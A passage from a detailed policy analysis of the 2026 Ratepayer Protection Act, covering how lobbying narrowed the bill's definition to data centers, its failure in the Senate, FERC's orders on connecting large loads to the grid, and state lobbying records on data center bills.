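| Two 60-megawatt data centers on one campus, with separate connections | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 150-megawatt steel mill with one grid connection | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
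| 90-megawatt data center | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The rest of the substitute matches the introduced bill, including the cost standard, the guarantees, the deadlines and the exemption for states that had already acted.

The new test resembles one requested by Industrial Energy Consumers of America, which represents manufacturers that use a lot of energy. The group had sent committee leaders its own definition. Shimel only paraphrases that definition, so the comparison is limited to its main elements.

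| Element | Manufacturers' proposal, as Shimel describes it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the load must be computing | Primarily | "Primarily" |
| What uses the power | Information-technology equipment | "Information technology infrastructure and related systems" |
| Purpose of the equipment | Not given | Data storage and "computational applications and services" |

The two texts agree on the most important point, that computing must be the main use of the electricity. The substitute's "related systems" probably includes cooling, which is a large part of many data centers' demand. Both texts use ordinary terms for a data center, so two drafters could have chosen them independently. Matching punctuation or an odd phrase in both would be much better evidence of copying.

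### The order of events

The events are numbered from day 0, when the bill was introduced on June 18, to day 12, the date on the substitute. Shimel describes the rewrite as a "documented seven-day sequence", which can fit this numbering because the seven days run from the manufacturers' letters on day 5 to day 12.

| Date in 2026 | Days after introduction | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | 0 | Evans and Castor introduce the bill |
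| June 23 | 5 | Steelmakers oppose it; industrial energy users propose a narrower definition |
| June 24 | 6 | The House Energy Subcommittee votes on it |
| June 25 | 7 | The Data Center Coalition, Google and Microsoft publicly back it, by Shimel's count |
| June 30 | 12 | Date stamped on the substitute |
| July 17 | 29 | Steelmakers endorse the substitute |
| July 21 | 33 | The full committee approves the narrower bill, 52–0 |

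*AISI Letters and Government Submissions*, the American Iron and Steel Institute's log of its correspondence, confirms that the trade group wrote in "strong opposition" to the bill on June 23 and in support of the substitute on July 17. The steelmakers gave their public thanks on July 21, although Shimel puts both the thanks and the coalition's reversal at "day 12+", which could suggest that they came around the end of June.

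The substitute is stamped 9:41 a.m. on June 30, which is when House staff produced this version of the file. They may have decided to narrow the bill earlier, and people outside Congress may not have seen the text until later. Staff also had an ordinary reason to finish any amendment by July 1. National Taxpayers Union's *Energy and Commerce Committee Should Pass Load Forecasting Bill*, a letter sent the same day as the stamp, shows that the full committee had first planned to take up the bill on that date.

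Shimel's timeline also begins too late. Manufacturers could have objected to the broad definition in April, when the committee held a hearing on the discussion draft. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2026) from that hearing includes a letter from the Steel Manufacturers Association, a different trade group from the one that wrote in June. The association complained about electricity prices and asked for faster permits and more power plants, but it didn't ask for an exemption or mention the bill.

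### The case for covering every large customer

The coalition backed the introduced bill but opposed the substitute. Its president, Josh Levi, objected that the committee had singled out one industry and left Americans "vulnerable to the costs associated with large load growth from other industries" (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*).

The objection is reasonable, since a canceled factory can leave other customers with the same costs as a canceled data center. *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), a statement from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, similarly argues that every customer above 100 megawatts should pay for the upgrades it needs.

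However, the change would not have increased what any data center owed under the standard. Shimel asks why an industry committed to paying its full costs would oppose the obligation once it applied mainly to data centers. One possible reason is that data centers also pay general rates, so they would share the cost of a failed factory project. Another is that Congress could more easily tighten a law that covers only one industry, because steelmakers and chemical companies would have no reason to resist. Both reasons would be rational, but Levi gave neither publicly.

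The coalition may not have spoken for all of its members. Google and Microsoft had endorsed the original bill, and as of July 22 neither had publicly changed its position, according to Davidson. They may still have supported it, or they may have preferred to let their trade association object.

### The case for exempting manufacturers

The 100-megawatt cutoff mattered to steelmakers. An electric arc furnace mill draws 40 to 200 megawatts, according to the Steel Manufacturers Association's letter. The more than 100 such mills in the country together draw up to 10 or 11 gigawatts, an average of around 100 megawatts each. The original definition would have covered many of them if they signed new power contracts, and a mill just below the cutoff could have crossed it by expanding.

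In *AISI Commends House Energy and Commerce Committee Passage of Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), Kevin Dempsey, president of the American Iron and Steel Institute, argued that the narrower bill would spare steelmakers new costs and regulation. He said steelmakers had worked with their communities for decades to keep rates stable and the grid reliable. The institute wanted the exemption to cover future plants as well as existing ones.

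The burden on existing mills would probably have been small. The standard applied only to customers who requested or signed a contract after the bill became law, and only to upgrades needed to serve them. A mill that renewed its contract and needed no new equipment would have owed nothing extra. A company planning a new mill or a large expansion had more reason to worry, because it might have had to put up a guarantee for a substation or power plant years before selling any steel.

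Shimel accepts that an established mill is often a safer customer than a speculative data center campus but objects that the substitute replaces a test of risk with an industry label. This is a good criticism, because the final wording covers a data center owned by one of the world's richest companies but not a new factory whose owner is close to bankruptcy. Congress could have kept the broad definition and let utilities accept smaller guarantees from customers with strong credit or long records of paying their bills. That would have helped established steelmakers without exempting every future factory.

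The case for a narrow bill is stronger if it is meant to address the recent surge in demand, since data centers account for most of that surge. Castor made roughly this argument at the committee's session. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), the congresswoman cited an average increase in electric bills of more than 18% over a year and a half and warned that "huge hyperscale data centers" could push bills higher still. A month earlier, supporters had described a wider problem. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction* quotes Bob Latta, the subcommittee's chairman, on rate increases from data centers "and other large load operations".

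### Too weak, or unnecessary

Two Democrats who said Congress should do more still voted for the bill. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House committee, called it and the other bills before the subcommittee "not nearly enough" and proposed a national moratorium, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. Paul Tonko of New York told colleagues, "We are not doing what this moment demands of us." They may have seen no harm in making states hold hearings.

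In a letter to the subcommittee, Food & Water Watch (2026) conceded that some of the bills might protect customers from certain utility costs, but warned that together they could create "a false impression" of comprehensive protection. Voters who believed that Congress had dealt with the issue might put less pressure on their states. It is hard to know whether they would, but the promises in the committee's press release make the concern reasonable.

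The American Public Power Association, which represents city-owned utilities, supported the bill's goal but objected to another federal requirement to hold proceedings. In a letter in the April hearing record, it said many of its members had already written rates for data centers or were doing so, and it feared the requirement would duplicate or slow that work. The bill's exemption for earlier proceedings partly addresses this concern, but a utility that had not held one by the time the bill became law would still have to meet the federal deadlines.

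The association wrote that Treasury rules prevent city-owned utilities from signing customized contracts longer than three years with large customers, and it asked for the limit to be raised to 20 years. At $6 million a year, a three-year contract would bring in only $18 million toward the $60 million substation. The utility could ask for more money up front, but a longer contract would make it much easier to recover the rest. For these utilities, changing the Treasury rules might protect customers more than the bill would.

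Outside experts also expected little direct effect. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way as more states adopt large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, told Roll Call that the bill was useful for expressing support for state and local efforts but that its direct impact would be more limited.

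### The votes in Congress

The House Energy and Commerce Committee began its session on the evening of July 20 and approved the substitute 52–0 the next day. Roll Call gives the month as June, but *House committee approves data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026) was published on July 21, the day of the vote. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had once hoped the House would pass the bill before the August recess.

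The full House passed the bill on September 16 by 417–3. Leaders used suspension of the rules, a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and that they usually reserve for bills with broad support. Democrats Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez voted against it. Roll Call noted that Evans and Castor were in competitive races, as were many of the bill's 35 Republican cosponsors.

The Senate was less receptive from the start. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced S. 5028 on July 16 (Jones, 2026, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions*). Husted was in a close race against Sherrod Brown, who had attacked him for supporting data centers. Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate energy committee, had said in June that data center legislation was not a priority for the committee.

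With little time left before the elections, the Senate's quickest way to pass the bill was by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. A Democrat blocked it the day after the House vote (Weaver, 2026, *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*). Republicans then forced a recorded vote on September 30. The bill got 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Only four Democrats voted for it (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*).

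Senate Democrats said they opposed the bill because it was too weak. Dick Durbin of Illinois agreed that data centers should pay for the upgrades they need, but he said the bill did nothing to require this and called it a "Big Tech distraction". Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, had introduced a separate bill that would make large customers finance the grid equipment they need and give them reliable transmission service in return. Republicans accused Democrats of denying relief to families.

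Election politics probably mattered too. Almost every House Democrat who voted had supported the bill two weeks earlier, when it was just as weak. By late September, passing it would have given Husted something to show Ohio voters. National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats dismissed the bill as little more than political messaging. They could have sincerely believed this and also wanted to deny Husted a victory.

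Data centers' energy costs came up again in a larger bill. Lee had mentioned in July that they were being discussed in talks about energy permits. By November 20 the Senate had passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which aims to speed up federal reviews of power plants and transmission lines. The bill would also force data centers to pay for energy costs, according to the headline on an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). DiGangi (2026), in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*, reported that some Democrats objected to its changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while others thought they could not get a better deal from a Republican president. Congress has since approved the bill and sent it to President Trump, according to Patel (2026), in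 *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*.

A rule that forced data centers to pay would go further than the Ratepayer Protection Act, which left the decision to the states, so the headline doesn't mean that Congress revived the Act. The American Iron and Steel Institute welcomed the Senate's passage of the permitting bill, which suggests that any charge the bill places on data centers does not extend to steel mills.

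The September 30 vote is the last reported Senate action on the Act itself. If the Senate does not pass H.R. 9340 by January 3, 2027, the bill will expire with the current Congress, like the others, and the House's 417–3 vote will not carry over.

### What the rewrite shows about influence

The change in the definition is better evidence of influence than most lobbying records provide. The 100-megawatt threshold had been public since April, and the bill as introduced made it slightly broader. A week after the manufacturers objected, the committee had a draft that made the change they wanted, in wording similar to theirs. The American Iron and Steel Institute then thanked the committee's leaders for "hearing our concerns and narrowing this bill". The timing supports the institute's account, although trade groups like to take credit for favorable changes.

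Other pressures also favored limiting the bill to data centers. The public was angry about data centers, not steel mills, and members in close races had more to gain from a bill aimed at data centers. Pallone's call for a moratorium, the day after the steelmakers' letter, drew still more attention to them. Committee leaders may also have wanted to settle a dispute with manufacturers before a full House vote. In that case, the letters mattered mainly because leaders learned from them about opposition they could easily remove.

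It is unknown who wrote the new definition. Shimel says the timing is evidence of influence but does not prove authorship, and wants the committee to explain who drafted the substitute and whom they consulted. Comparing the manufacturers' full letter with the committee's working drafts could settle whether staff copied it. But the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so the drafts would probably have to come from someone involved.

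The Data Center Coalition, Google and Microsoft all supported the broad version of the bill and didn't get it, so the rewrite doesn't fit a simple story in which the richest lobby wins. Among the groups that named the bill in their filings, industrial interests outnumbered data center and technology groups by 14 to 8, but that is weak evidence for why the industrial interests prevailed. Their request also required the bill's sponsors to give up very little.

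The dispute over scope left the bill's main weakness in place. The April draft, the June bill and the substitute all allowed states to reject the standard. Lobbyists may have secured this option before April, or the drafters may have included it because states have long been responsible for retail rates. Comparing the drafts can't settle which, because it can only reveal influence over wording that changed.

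The Senate vote is even harder to interpret. The coalition opposed the narrower bill, and the bill failed, but the coalition probably did little to defeat it. Durbin and Heinrich attacked the bill for being too easy on data centers, and nearly all of its support came from Republicans, who generally favor building more of them. A study that measured lobbying success by whether a group got the outcome it wanted would still count the vote as a win for the coalition.

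## What lobbying reports miss: FERC and the White House

POLITICO found that just over 20 groups reported lobbying on executive branch action on data centers between April and June 2026. By then, about 220 commenters had taken part in a single FERC case. An appendix to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) lists them all.

The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the commenters had about seven months rather than three. State agencies, members of Congress, grid operators, tribal bodies and private individuals, who rarely appear as lobbying clients, also make up roughly a quarter of the commenters. That still leaves about 160 companies and groups, and some of those entries cover several organizations, including one that combines nine environmental and consumer groups.

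### Work that never reaches a lobbying report

The gap exists mainly because lobbying disclosure rules exempt comments in public proceedings, so a company can usually pay lawyers and economists for months of work on a filing and report none of it.

Lobbying reports only partly cover private meetings. FERC's April 2026 *Order Regarding Intent to Act* mentioned "numerous meetings with stakeholders" on the case. Only meetings with senior officials, such as FERC's five commissioners, could count as lobbying contacts.

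Companies also try to influence PJM, which writes many of the rules that FERC later reviews. PJM is a private company, so its managers and members aren't federal officials, and nobody has to report efforts to persuade them.

Lobbying reports for late 2026 could show even less of this work while efforts to influence FERC grow. Since June 18, 2026, FERC has handled the matter as formal cases, one for each grid operator. Commissioner Judy Chang warned that ex parte rules, which restrict private talks about a pending case, would now limit informal discussions with interested parties.

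### Wright's request and the dispute over authority

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider rules for how large customers connect to the interstate transmission system. FERC's *Notice Extending Comment Period for Proposed ANOPR* gives the general cutoff as 20 megawatts. In an ANOPR, or advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an agency asks for views before it drafts a rule. Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025). The law he used lets an energy secretary propose rules to FERC but doesn't require FERC to adopt them, as JD Supra notes.

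Wright claimed that connecting large loads directly to the transmission system "falls squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction". Mondaq's *Administration Tees Up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large Load Interconnections* says FERC had not historically claimed authority over most such connections. The Energy Department argued that states would lose nothing, because FERC would not regulate retail sales to the connected customers or decide where power plants go.

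FERC first allowed two weeks for comments, then extended the deadline to November 21. NARUC, which represents state utility regulators, put the number of initial comments at about 175 in its *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*. By April the record ran to more than 3,500 pages. All 19 state commissions that filed comments worried that FERC would or could intrude on their authority over retail service. New Project Media's *State regulators fire initial salvos against FERC rulemaking over large-load interconnection* called this the first major clash in a national fight over who controls the line of large customers waiting to connect to the grid.

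Regulators from most of PJM's territory also filed together through their regional organization, OPSI (2025), though Ohio's commission abstained. The national association of state consumer advocates was blunter than the regulators. It quoted the department's assurance about state authority and replied, "Nothing in the ANOPR supports that conclusion."

Several data center companies were wary of a single federal process, even though one might have suited them because they want power quickly and build in many states. The Data Center Coalition asked for "a measured approach" that respected the historic balance between federal and state roles. Meta warned that a detailed national rule could slow down utilities that were already connecting data centers efficiently. Equinix, which operates data centers, took no position on who should have authority and asked only that governments coordinate.

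Their caution makes sense because a legally questionable rule could leave developers waiting for the courts. Talen Energy, which owns power plants, predicted "unnecessary legal disputes" between FERC and the states, and Chevron raised the same concern. The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favors competitive power markets, accepted that FERC had authority over loads connected directly to the transmission system but doubted that FERC should use it as Wright proposed.

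### The orders of June 18, 2026

FERC missed Wright's deadline. Two weeks before the deadline, the commissioners announced that they would act by the end of June. On June 18, the day Evans and Castor introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act in the House, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous.

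Each order made a preliminary finding that the operator's tariff, its official book of rates and terms, appeared to be unjust or unreasonable. PJM and the companies that own its transmission lines had 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it. They could ask for a pause of up to 90 days to prepare their own proposals. FERC raised four main concerns about PJM:

- The tariff has no clear process for studying what a large new customer would do to the grid. FERC suggested that a study should take 60 to 90 days.
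- The public can't easily see which grid upgrades serve large customers or what they cost, and the tariff has no standard agreement for recovering those costs.
- It offers no special service to large customers willing to cut their use when the grid is strained, unless they share a site with a power plant.
- It lacks clear terms for power plants built to serve a large customer nearby.

FERC also claimed less authority than Wright had suggested. A data center usually buys power from a utility, and the utility asks the grid operator for transmission service to supply it. FERC asserted exclusive authority over how operators study those requests. It left states in charge of the retail sale, who may sell power to the data center, and where developers build. The commissioners wrote that they did not need to settle the rest of the question "at this time".

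Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that FERC had done less than the administration wanted but had put the grid operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators' answers were inadequate, and that he meant this "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

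FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, defended issuing orders instead of a national rule mainly by arguing that orders were faster. FERC began work on an earlier rule, on connecting power plants, in July 2021, and five years later the grid operators and utilities still hadn't finished complying with it. But the orders covered only the six operators, which serve nearly two-thirds of the demand subject to FERC-regulated rates, so they did nothing directly for customers elsewhere. Swett invited utilities in other regions to make their own filings and did not rule out a national rule later.

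FERC also suggested a different definition of a large load, covering new commercial and industrial customers of at least 50 megawatts that connect at more than 69 kilovolts, with separate treatment for those that share a site with a power plant. Wright's proposal would have covered a 30-megawatt data center, but FERC's would not. FERC's definition would cover a new 150-megawatt steel mill just like a data center of the same size. The data center industry got from FERC, at least provisionally, the equal treatment it was about to lose in the House.

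### Who would pay for grid upgrades

A proposed cost recovery agreement is the part of the orders closest to the dispute in Congress. Under the agreement, the utility that requests transmission service for a data center would promise to cover the cost of the upgrades. Commissioner David Rosner said households would not be "left on the hook" if the data center never opened.

As with the cancellation payments in state contracts, the protection depends on the amount promised. Chang argued that agreements may not protect customers if the payments are unrelated to the actual cost of serving a particular load.

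If the data center does open, the agreement changes less than its name implies. Commissioner Lindsay See wrote that FERC was continuing its policy of putting most upgrade costs into the general transmission rates that most customers pay. See made this conditional on operators keeping those costs down, for example by using technology that carries more power over existing lines. Under the orders, an operator that chose a conventional upgrade would have to show why such technology wouldn't work or wouldn't be cheaper or faster.

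In PJM, those general rates can make customers pay for transmission lines far away. Buckeye Power, which supplies electric cooperatives, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth around Virginia's data centers had led to roughly $12 billion in transmission investment across the region. PJM divides half the cost of major regional reliability projects among its zones by their share of peak demand, and the other half by how much each zone uses the project. A zone with 10% of peak demand would therefore pay $50 million toward a $1 billion line even if it didn't use the line.

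### PJM's own process, and what FERC rejected

PJM usually develops rule changes through meetings with utilities, power plant owners, large customers and other interested parties. Its board then decides what to file with FERC, which can accept a reasonable proposal even if it would have preferred another. LaCerte told PJM that this gave it the advantage of being "first wielder of the pen". A company that persuades PJM to adopt its wording may never need to persuade FERC that the wording is best.

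On January 16, 2026, PJM's board announced the results of one such process on large loads. The board planned better forecasts, a faster track for new power plants, and a voluntary program for data centers to bring their own generation. Some new large customers without enough generation would have to cut their power use before PJM turned to other emergency measures.

The same day, the governors of all 13 PJM states met with the White House's energy council and called for stronger measures. They wanted an emergency auction by September to buy power from new plants under 15-year commitments. Utilities serving new data centers would pay for the power, unless the data centers had arranged their own supply or agreed to cut their use when asked. PJM then opened another round of meetings on the auction and later added the rules on cutting power.

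All this could affect a data center's costs as much as a bill in Congress. Lobbying reports would include contacts with the White House council's officials, but not the PJM meetings where participants negotiated the details.

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of grid operator PJM's plan for connecting large loads, including interim service and rules on bringing new capacity. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported two objections to the plan to cut power to large customers without matching new generation. It intruded on state authority, and it appeared to be discriminatory, treating some customers worse than others without good reason. The first objection relied on the line between federal and state power, which state regulators had used in November 2025 to argue against a broad FERC rule.

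The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). They appear to have used all the time available, since the 60 days plus a full 90-day pause ended the day before, a Sunday. PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible service, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and disclosure of costs.

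Studying a data center and a nearby power plant together could avoid some upgrades, because the plant may leave little extra power for distant lines to carry. But a year is at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days that FERC suggested for studying a large load, so developers who want power quickly have a reason to object. The June order gave other parties 30 days to respond to PJM's answer. If that schedule still applies, the next comments are due in mid-December.

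### What four commenters asked for and got

The docket, FERC's public file on the case, lets readers compare requests with results. The requests below come from Talen, Meta, NARUC and the Joint Consumer Advocates, who represent utility customers in Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois.

| Commenter | Request | What FERC did |
|---|---|---|
| Talen Energy | Don't rely on this rulemaking, because legal disputes would cause delay | Issued six orders instead of proposing a rule |
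| Meta | Start with guidance, best practices and some minimum standards, not one national rule | Let each region propose its own terms, but wants them in binding tariffs |
| NARUC | Respect state authority; if FERC writes a rule, make large loads pay 100% of upgrade costs | Left retail service to the states, but kept most upgrade costs in general rates |
| Joint Consumer Advocates | Preserve state authority; protect households from higher bills and worse service caused by large loads that don't bring enough new capacity | Proposed cost recovery agreements, but rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads without matching generation |

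Talen's influence is the easiest to trace. Swett cited two pages of its comments to support the argument that a rulemaking would take too long. The citation doesn't prove that the comments changed anyone's mind, since agencies often cite comments that support a decision they have already made.

LaCerte went further and wrote that the comments as a whole had "shaped our decision" to issue regional orders. This is unusually direct evidence that an agency listened, but it is hard to say to whom, because state regulators, utilities and technology companies had all asked for flexibility. Meta would probably have gotten much the same result if it had filed nothing. Swett also gave a reason unrelated to any one commenter, the progress several grid operators had made on their own since October.

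NARUC got only part of what it wanted. Another filing on its website, listed under NARUC, contains a request for FERC to say clearly that it was not claiming authority over sales to end users, and FERC included such a statement in its June order. NARUC had also wanted a two-day conference in January to look for a consensus. FERC instead drew on discussions with state regulators in a separate, standing forum.

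The consumer advocates have the most reason to be disappointed. An agreement that covers the cost of wires does not address PJM's shortage of power plants. In June, FERC told PJM to report within 30 days on how it would secure enough generation for existing and new large customers, but in October it rejected most of PJM's plan. FERC may well have been right about the law, but households still lack the protection the advocates asked for.

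### The White House pledge

President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge dates from March 2026 and is recorded in a proclamation of March 4. Rosner summarized its central promise as data centers "paying their own way". If companies keep that promise, they would address much of the public's complaint about electric bills without action by Congress.

The pledge is voluntary, so it doesn't change what a utility can charge. In the earlier example of a $60 million substation built for a data center that never opened, a developer that had promised to pay its own way would arguably owe the full cost, not just the $45 million in its contract. But the utility could collect only what the contract and the utility's approved rates allowed.

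Companies can make the pledge binding by writing it into their contracts, and regulators can by approving stricter rates. LaCerte asked state commissions to check that their rates for large customers protect everyone else. He also told PJM to make its proposals fit with states' efforts to carry out the pledge. Rosner presented cost recovery agreements as a way to ensure data centers honor their commitments.

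The administration likewise defends the pledge by pointing to the rules that may follow it. In a statement from the Department of Energy (2026), Wright said the government was speeding up new energy projects while "delivering on President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge". Deputy Secretary James Danly said FERC's orders would advance the pledge by making costs more transparent and preventing unjust cost shifts. This is a reasonable defense of the overall policy but a weaker one of the pledge itself, since the protection would come from FERC's rules, which would apply to companies whether or not they had promised anything.

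Chang, who supported the orders, argued that FERC should review customer protections itself rather than depend on voluntary commitments, which "may fall short of optimal protection".

In their comments, the Joint Consumer Advocates wanted large customers to offset their demand with "timely, local, and adequate" new capacity. By that standard, a data center in PJM would pay its own way only if the promise covered its effect on capacity prices as well as the wires and substations it needs.

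### Former FERC commissioners

Some of the people who help companies influence these rules used to write them. Tanglis and O'Grady name three former FERC members with ties to companies that they connect to the data center industry:

- Former chairman Rich Glick's consulting firm, GQS, represents the Data Center Coalition in PJM's stakeholder process.
- Former commissioner Allison Clements is a partner at ASG, a consulting firm that Tanglis and O'Grady describe as working to promote data centers.
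- Former chairman Neil Chatterjee is on the advisory board of AiDASH, which makes tools for electric utilities.

Only Glick's firm has a stated role representing data center companies in a rulemaking process. Chatterjee's link to data centers is weak, because AiDASH's customers are utilities. Clements's position matters to the debate in Congress because she assessed the Ratepayer Protection Act for Roll Call as a former regulator. Tanglis and O'Grady, who work for Public Citizen, don't accuse any of the three of breaking a rule and include no response from them. Public Citizen also has a stake in the outcome and filed its own comments in the FERC case.

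PJM's rules are highly technical, and a former chairman understands them better than most lawyers do, so hiring a former regulator isn't proof of improper influence. But the public has trouble finding out about such work. Although lobbying reports list past government posts, a consultant who deals only with PJM doesn't have to file one.

### The argument in the filer's own words

Unlike lobbying reports, FERC's docket doesn't show how much a company spends on lobbying each quarter or which government jobs its lobbyists used to hold. Its great advantage is that filers have to make an argument, which opponents can answer in public.

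The Edison Electric Institute's lobbying entry on "data center issues generally" revealed little, but its comments to FERC were more specific. The institute wrote that the agency could "advance meaningful reforms without wading into the most sensitive jurisdictional issues". It pointed to recent work by grid operators, states and utilities as a faster way to get results. The comments make clear that the utilities wanted FERC to act but to leave the states' authority over retail customers alone.

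## What state lobbying records show

States approve retail electricity rates, grant many of the tax breaks that data centers receive, and share control over construction with towns and counties. Federal lobbying reports do not cover lobbying over these decisions. Each state has its own disclosure law, and nobody appears to have combined the records of many states into a count like POLITICO's.

California, Ohio and New York considered major data center bills in 2026. California enacted seven laws, after its legislature and governor had stopped or weakened most such proposals in 2025. Ohio's main bill stalled, and New York became the first state to pause large projects.

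### What lobbyists must disclose in each state

In California, organizations report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying in total and which bills they lobbied on. They don't have to report how much they spent on each bill, as Ortiz and Johnson (2026) note in *The Data Center Backlash Is Here*, an analysis for the news organization CalMatters. The federal form doesn't require spending by bill either.

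Ohio lobbyists register for each employer and, three times a year, list the bills they worked on. They report their spending on officials, such as meals, but not what their clients pay them. New York lobbyists file every two months and report both their fees and the bills they worked on.

State records therefore show what a utility spent on lobbying in California but not in Ohio, where the best available measure is the number of lobbyists. New York's filings could in principle provide both figures, but nobody appears to have published a tally for data centers.

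| | California | Ohio | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Spending totals and bills lobbied on | Numbers of lobbyists and their employers | Public statements by supporters and opponents |
| Who lobbied | Utilities, Amazon, business groups, unions | Google, Meta, other developers, the Data Center Coalition | A digital infrastructure group and a county development agency against; environmental and community groups in favor |
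| What the bills would do | Make data centers pay more grid costs, report water use and undergo environmental review | Create a separate electricity rate class, regulate water use and halve a tax break for new projects | Pause permits for large data centers for a year |
| Result | Governor signed all seven bills in September 2026 | Bill stalled in June 2026, but leaders may revive it | Governor ordered a narrower pause in July 2026; the bill still awaited a decision in early December |

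### California in 2025 and 2026

California's first attempt to regulate data centers produced very little. CalMatters' *Big Tech blocks California data center rules, leaving only a study requirement* describes what happened to four proposals in 2025:

- State Senator Steve Padilla's bill began as a plan for a separate electricity rate for data centers. At one stage it also required large batteries and pushed utilities to supply them with carbon-free power by 2030. The final version only ordered a study.
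- Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made operators report their water use.
- A bill on disclosing electricity use stalled in the Senate's suspense file, where appropriations committees often stop bills without much public debate.
- Padilla put a proposal for clean-power incentives on hold until 2026.

Regulators have until January 1, 2027, to finish the study, according to Hanson Bridgett's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed Data Center Law Relating to Water Supply*. Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network, which represents ratepayers, called the law "toothless" because it directed regulators to study something they could already investigate.

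The industry mainly argued that strict rules would send projects, tax revenue and construction jobs to other states. Newsom gave a similar reason for the veto, writing that he didn't want to impose requirements without knowing their full effect on businesses and consumers. Freedman replied that developers who mainly wanted cheap power would not be applying in a state with such high electricity rates. Developers had requested 18.7 gigawatts of service in California, which suggests that many would pay for other advantages, perhaps speed or a location near customers. Some of those requests are speculative, though, so they are weaker evidence than signed contracts.

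When legislators tried again in 2026, lobbying grew. Ortiz and Johnson examined the filings for the first half of the year.

| Organization | Reported California lobbying | Period in 2026 | Connection to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | $2.86 million | April to June | Less than 5% of spending, according to the company |
| Amazon | More than $500,000 | January to June | Several of the 33 bills it lobbied on |
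| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | More than $100,000 | January to June | Data center bills, among others |
| Anthropic | Nearly $90,000 | January to June | Lobbied on the subject but took no position on any bill |
| Data Center Coalition | About $60,000 | January to June | Opposed nearly every bill to regulate data centers |

PG&E spent more on lobbying than it had in any quarter since 1999 except one in 2018. Ortiz and Johnson ranked the company as the top spender among supporters of data centers, but a spokesperson told them that data center issues accounted for less than 5% of that spending, or at most $143,000. The public can't verify the percentage from the filing.

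Amazon's total is just as hard to interpret. If the company had lobbied on all seven data center bills and split $500,000 evenly among its 33 bills, about $106,000 would have gone toward those seven. Amazon spent over $1.7 million in California in 2025, and its first-half total for 2026 was well below that pace, so its overall spending is not evidence of a new campaign over data centers.

The Data Center Coalition's lobbying spending in California is better evidence of an increase, since it included the group's second and third highest quarterly totals ever. The amounts were still small, and the coalition spent about 15 times as much on federal lobbying over the same six months.

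The filings do not show Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI lobbying directly on data centers in the 2026 session. Freedman said trade and business groups acted as "a mouthpiece for the tech industry". Freedman's description is plausible because several of these companies belong to the Data Center Coalition, but membership doesn't prove that a company chose the group's position on each bill. Utilities and the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members include utility workers, also lobbied on the bills.

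The seven bills fell into three groups. SB 886, AB 2383 and SB 1168 aimed to move grid costs from households to data centers. AB 1577, AB 2469 and AB 2619 dealt with water use and, in some cases, other resources. SB 887 required environmental review for every data center project but offered faster approval to those that met standards for saving water and energy.

The offer in SB 887 resembles a bargain Freedman suggested after the 2025 session, in which developers would accept higher costs in return for speed. The coalition rejected the terms, and its Western government affairs director, Khara Boender, said the clean power standards were "not attainable", according to Canary Media's *Major data center bills advance in California despite industry pushback*. If she is right, the faster approval would be worthless. Industry groups also objected that SB 886 could force data centers to cut back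 computing used for health care and government services, and that it singled out one kind of large customer. The coalition made the second objection in Congress too.

On August 28, legislators announced a compromise on SB 886 and AB 2383, negotiated with Newsom's participation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the compromise creates separate rules, under state regulators, for data centers' grid connections, use of power lines and power supply. The rules are meant to keep other customers from paying for abandoned projects. In the final votes, SB 886 passed the Senate 28–10 and the Assembly 49–7, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office.

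Newsom signed all seven bills on September 21 (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*). They included a requirement to disclose water use, less than a year after Newsom had vetoed one. CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers as voters turn against* (2026) attributed the change to growing public opposition.

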